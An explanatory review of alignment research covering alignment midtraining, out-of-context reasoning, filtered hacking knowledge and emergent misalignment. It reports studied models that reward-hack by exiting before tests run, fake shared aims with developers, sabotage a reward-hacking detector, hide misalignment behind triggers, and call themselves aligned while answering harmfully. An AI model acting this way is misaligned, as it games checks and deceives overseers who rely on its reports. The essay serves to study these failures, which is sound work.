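### Rules that a model has only read about

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured what happens with such examples. Alignment midtraining means training a model on documents about how it should behave before it learns to act as an assistant, as Anthropic did with its constitution. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. A document called the Charter assigns each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. An AI that only maximises profit instead picks the cheapest crew.

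GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, was first trained on many documents about AIs that follow the Charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. So the documents determined which of two possible rules the model learned from ambiguous examples, as supporters of the method hope they will.

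But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI chose profit over the Charter, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether a model would apply rules that it had read about but not practised. The documents covered all seven clauses of the Charter, but the practice examples, which now always followed the Charter, involved only five. The model learned those five completely. On the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53%, and from 26% to 37% for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. Some of this gain came from the documents' worked examples of those two clauses, and it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions.

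In a second invented setting, a version of the programming language Python, the models practised four unusual rules and only read about four others. As they practised the first four, they became less likely to follow the others.

The results also depended on the type of training. On Gemma 4 26B, the documents increased Charter-following choices by 34% when the model then learned from supervised examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

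These findings are less favourable than Anthropic's, but the two groups tested different things. A model that understands why blackmail is wrong can work out that it shouldn't frame someone for a crime either. It can't work out in the same way that, when two crews have made the same number of voyages, the one that has waited longer goes first, so it has to remember that rule and apply it. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and they point out that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones they used.

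An agent that understands privacy could work out that a supplier doesn't need customers' home addresses, but it would have to remember a company policy that customer files stay in one country. Explaining the reasons for rules should help more with the first than with the second, which probably needs practice on varied jobs or a program that enforces it.

In either case, asking the agent about the rule is a poor test of whether it will follow it. After the 2% change to its training examples, GLM-4.5-Air still explained and endorsed the Charter about as often as before, although it now usually chose profit. An evaluator has to give the agent new jobs in which the easiest way to finish would break the rule, and watch what it does. Slutzky and colleagues recommend treating safety on new tasks as a separate problem, because neither competence on new tasks nor safety on practised ones guarantees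 it.

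## Lessons from training that combine in unintended ways

Models often fail to follow a rule that they have only read about, as when GLM-4.5-Air failed to follow parts of the Charter. Developers want a model to apply the good rules it has read to what it is doing. But training text also describes how safety tests work, how people cheat on them and how weapons are made, and developers don't want the model to apply that information in the same way.

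### Acting on a description

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from training that isn't in the prompt, without writing out any steps. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) studied it because a model trained on papers about a safety test might recognise the test and work out how to pass it.

Researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of these habits, but not on examples of them. Then they asked it questions in English and told it to answer as one of the chatbots would.

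After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. When they used 300 different wordings instead, it behaved correctly 17% of the time. The 17% is an average over seven habits, so a model could reach it by mastering one and almost completely failing at the rest. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

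In a harder version, the prompt named only the company, Latent AI, so the model had to combine the fact that Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored 9%. This low score is not surprising, since Balesni and colleagues found that models usually fail to combine two invented facts on request without writing out the steps.

A rare success can still matter if training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and another 10 points for being in German, a bonus the prompt didn't mention. One copy of the model had been trained on descriptions of the other chatbots but not of Pangolin. It never found the bonus and levelled off at 0.94 points. A second copy had been trained on Pangolin's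 description, which helped it find the bonus. After 500 training steps, it was writing in German 88% of the time and earned 9.16 points. Being rewarded for German also made it tend to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Working out what no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) left out the descriptions as well. They gave five famous cities meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They added small errors to the distances and used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away.

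One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually settles which is right. A person could do this with a globe and string, but the model saw the distances one at a time, and its training never included identifying the city.

When the researchers later asked which city it was, the model named it correctly 56% of the time. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. A copy that had not been fine-tuned essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and allowed no written reasoning. So the trained model probably identified the city during fine-tuning, not when it was asked.

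A likely reason is that treating City 50337 as Paris lets the model reuse what it already knows about distances from Paris, which improves thousands of predictions at once. The model gains no similar advantage from linking Russ's marriage to Hay's birthplace when it learns them as separate facts.

Other inferences were less reliable. The model could often state a simple rule (divide by three and round down) from pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6, but it struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When it had to apply one inferred rule to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though it had been trained on combinations of other rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

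Later work suggests that these results may involve less reasoning than they imply. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many published cases, fine-tuning essentially adds one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state, whatever the input. This pushes the model towards a general concept, which affects its answers to many kinds of questions. Training only such a list produced the same kind of generalisation.

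Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism also makes models state falsehoods, because models link concepts that occur together whether or not they are otherwise related. For example, if everyone in the training data who lives in a certain town also keeps bees, a model told that a new person lives there may say that she keeps bees.

Models can also infer which sources are more reliable. In another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training examples agreed with one outlet 75% of the time. GPT-3 then matched that outlet's descriptions of new chatbots in 92% of cases. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains such results as models inferring the hypothesis that best fits the examples, here that one outlet is more reliable.

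### Rebuilding what a filter removed

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't take them back, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. So some developers remove dangerous material from the training data instead of relying on refusals. Treutlein and colleagues point out that hints may remain, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures, and that a model might use them to piece together the missing knowledge.

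The city experiment by Treutlein and colleagues is only partial evidence for this worry. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and had to work out which known city the label stood for. Rebuilding a missing procedure would mean producing something new from several parts, which is closer to combining two inferred rules, a task the model did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage it in situations that matter for safety, but models have since become much better at latent reasoning. A model that can reason in writing can also combine the pieces there instead of out of context, provided it can recall them.

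Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much ability can remain after training data is filtered. The Chinese company Moonshot announced the model, which has downloadable weights, in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown as a side effect of training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

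Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make a program run code the model chose. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%, so the filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the released version kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3.

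The model may have rebuilt the missing skill from harmless programming lessons, but other explanations fit the numbers equally well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, so it inherited whatever hacking skill K3 had. In tests by British and American government institutes, published by the US standards agency NIST, K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. The filter may also have missed some material. And the test supplies the program's source code and a hint, so a good programmer with little knowledge of hacking could work out a good deal on the spot.

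To show that recombination was the cause, researchers would have to train models from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides half of the comparison. It includes models trained on unfiltered, weakly filtered and strongly filtered text, where the filtering is meant to limit what they know about biological threats. For the other half, researchers would train models on filtered text after also removing the harmless documents that contain one of the pieces needed for the dangerous ability. If removing any one piece eliminated that ability, while the model could still use the other pieces for ordinary work, recombination would be the best explanation.

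### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In the experiments so far, we can tell which pieces of information the model combined. This is harder for emergent misalignment, where narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues found it by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For example, the fine-tuned model recommended dangerous actions to bored users and declared that AIs should enslave humans.

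In two control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the user explained that it was for a computer security class. So the effect depends on what the conversation implies about why the assistant wrote the flawed code, as well as on the code itself. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and it then gave misaligned answers only with the trigger. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

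Other narrow training has similar effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to the same eight questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice.

All these researchers wrote or generated bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more natural route to misalignment. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend, which is possible whenever the reward doesn't specify how to earn it. The researchers gave a model documents describing tricks for passing programming tests, such as making a program exit with a success signal before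 the tests run. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming exercises from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. This first step is clearly composition and resembles the German film reviews, because the model turned a description into a way of earning reward. But around the time it began cheating regularly, it also got worse on tests unrelated to passing exercises. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time.

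Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude's safety training. Three remedies worked better:

- The researchers could prevent the cheating itself, for example by fixing the exercises.
- They could make the safety training more varied, so that it also covered work as an agent.
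- They could tell the model during training that cheating on these exercises was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, works much like the security class in Betley and colleagues' control experiment. The behaviour stays the same but no longer suggests bad intentions. Vetter and colleagues list two other proposed defences: mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data and suppressing particular concepts inside the network during fine-tuning. A defence that passes ordinary tests may still leave the problem in place. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that after common interventions the problem can remain but appear only when the context contains certain triggers.

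### A learned character

Under one explanation, emergent misalignment is a kind of composition. According to the Persona Selection Model, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2026, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) explains that secretly inserting flaws into code is evidence that the assistant is malicious, so training strengthens its malicious traits. On this account, the model learns the narrow behaviour from the fine-tuning data and the rest of the character from its original training. The character links the insecure code to the advice given to a bored user, much as an intermediate answer links the two steps of a two-step question.

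Some results outside misalignment follow the same pattern. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were in the 19th century.

Vetter and colleagues looked for such characters inside their four models. They compared models trained on good and bad advice to find features that had become more active after the bad advice. From these, they picked features that seemed to represent manipulation, sarcasm, an assistant freed of its restrictions, or something similar. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the well-behaved models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of the answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful training had. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost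 no effect. Weakening a suitable feature in a misaligned model reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

These experiments show that such features can control misaligned behaviour, but not that every model adopts the same villainous persona. Only a fifth of the candidate features produced misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest led to quite different answers, from dreams of being worshipped to lectures on how men and women should behave. Features that were good at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it.

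The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the content of these documents reliably made models misaligned. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves didn't, perhaps because a story about a villain isn't evidence that the assistant is a villain.

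If the model adopts a character, one would also expect it to describe itself accordingly. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model 350 questions ten times, and also asked it whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI or of a misaligned one:

| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
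|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Three of the models described themselves accurately, while the other three behaved harmfully but called themselves aligned. The model trained on insecure code recognised its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14%. A developer who relied on self-reports would have judged it safe. This is evidence against the models having a single consistent character, although a character who lies or deceives itself would also give such answers.

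### A trait that spreads

The rival explanation is that a model trained to do harm in some situations may also do harm in similar ones, just as it generalises anything else, without adopting a character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 12 combinations of models and harmful training data. Before the harmful training, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was to its average representation of the training data. After the training, a judge model scored the answers for harmfulness. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

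The format of the data also mattered, as the same content caused about half as much misalignment when it appeared as code instead of as advice. And there seems to be no shared direction inside the network that represents misalignment in general. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of the answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that same model lowered the figure to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

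Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to act evil, to see whether a deliberately adopted character gives the same pattern. On average over four models it didn't, with a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 after training on insecure code. But one of the four, Olmo, did show the pattern, with a correlation of −0.66 when told to act evil and −0.65 after the training. The correlations come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relation look less noisy than it is for single prompts.

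Distance predicts where misbehaviour appears better than it explains what kind appears. Vetter and colleagues mention that training on purely aesthetic preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. One example in such data is a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody. If models only extended what they had practised, a model trained on this data should develop worse taste without becoming misaligned. The misalignment is easier to explain if the original training text associated odd tastes with unpleasant people.

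Both explanations can be partly right. A model might adopt a character more fully the more a prompt resembles its fine-tuning data, which would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found. Wang, Engels and colleagues' fixed list of numbers doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because it could represent a character as easily as a general tendency to do harm. I think the evidence favours several learned characters or clusters of traits over a single evil persona, but it doesn't show that the model combines anything when it misbehaves.

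### Evidence that could decide

A better test would keep the amount of harm the same and vary only the character that the examples imply. Researchers could write two sets of equally bad financial advice in the same format, one from a careless adviser who means well and the other from an adviser who enjoys seeing clients lose money, and train a model on each. They could then ask both models questions that the two advisers would answer differently but harmlessly, such as how they feel when a rival's client gets rich. If the models have learned the advisers' characters along with the bad advice, the first model's answers should express pleasure and the second's resentment. The answers should differ little if only harmfulness has spread.

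In another test, researchers could train one model from scratch without stories about malicious people or AIs, and a second without an equal amount of neutral text about crime and accidents, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If emergent misalignment depends on learned characters, it should be weaker in the first model. Vetter and colleagues' experiment with villain stories tested only whether such stories are enough to cause misalignment, so it doesn't show whether they are necessary.

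The answer would affect where developers look for other bad behavior after they discover that a model has been cheating on programming exercises. If the harm spreads to similar tasks, they should first check other programming tasks. If the model has taken on the character of a cheat, they should check any task where a dishonest person might cheat, such as filling in an expenses claim.
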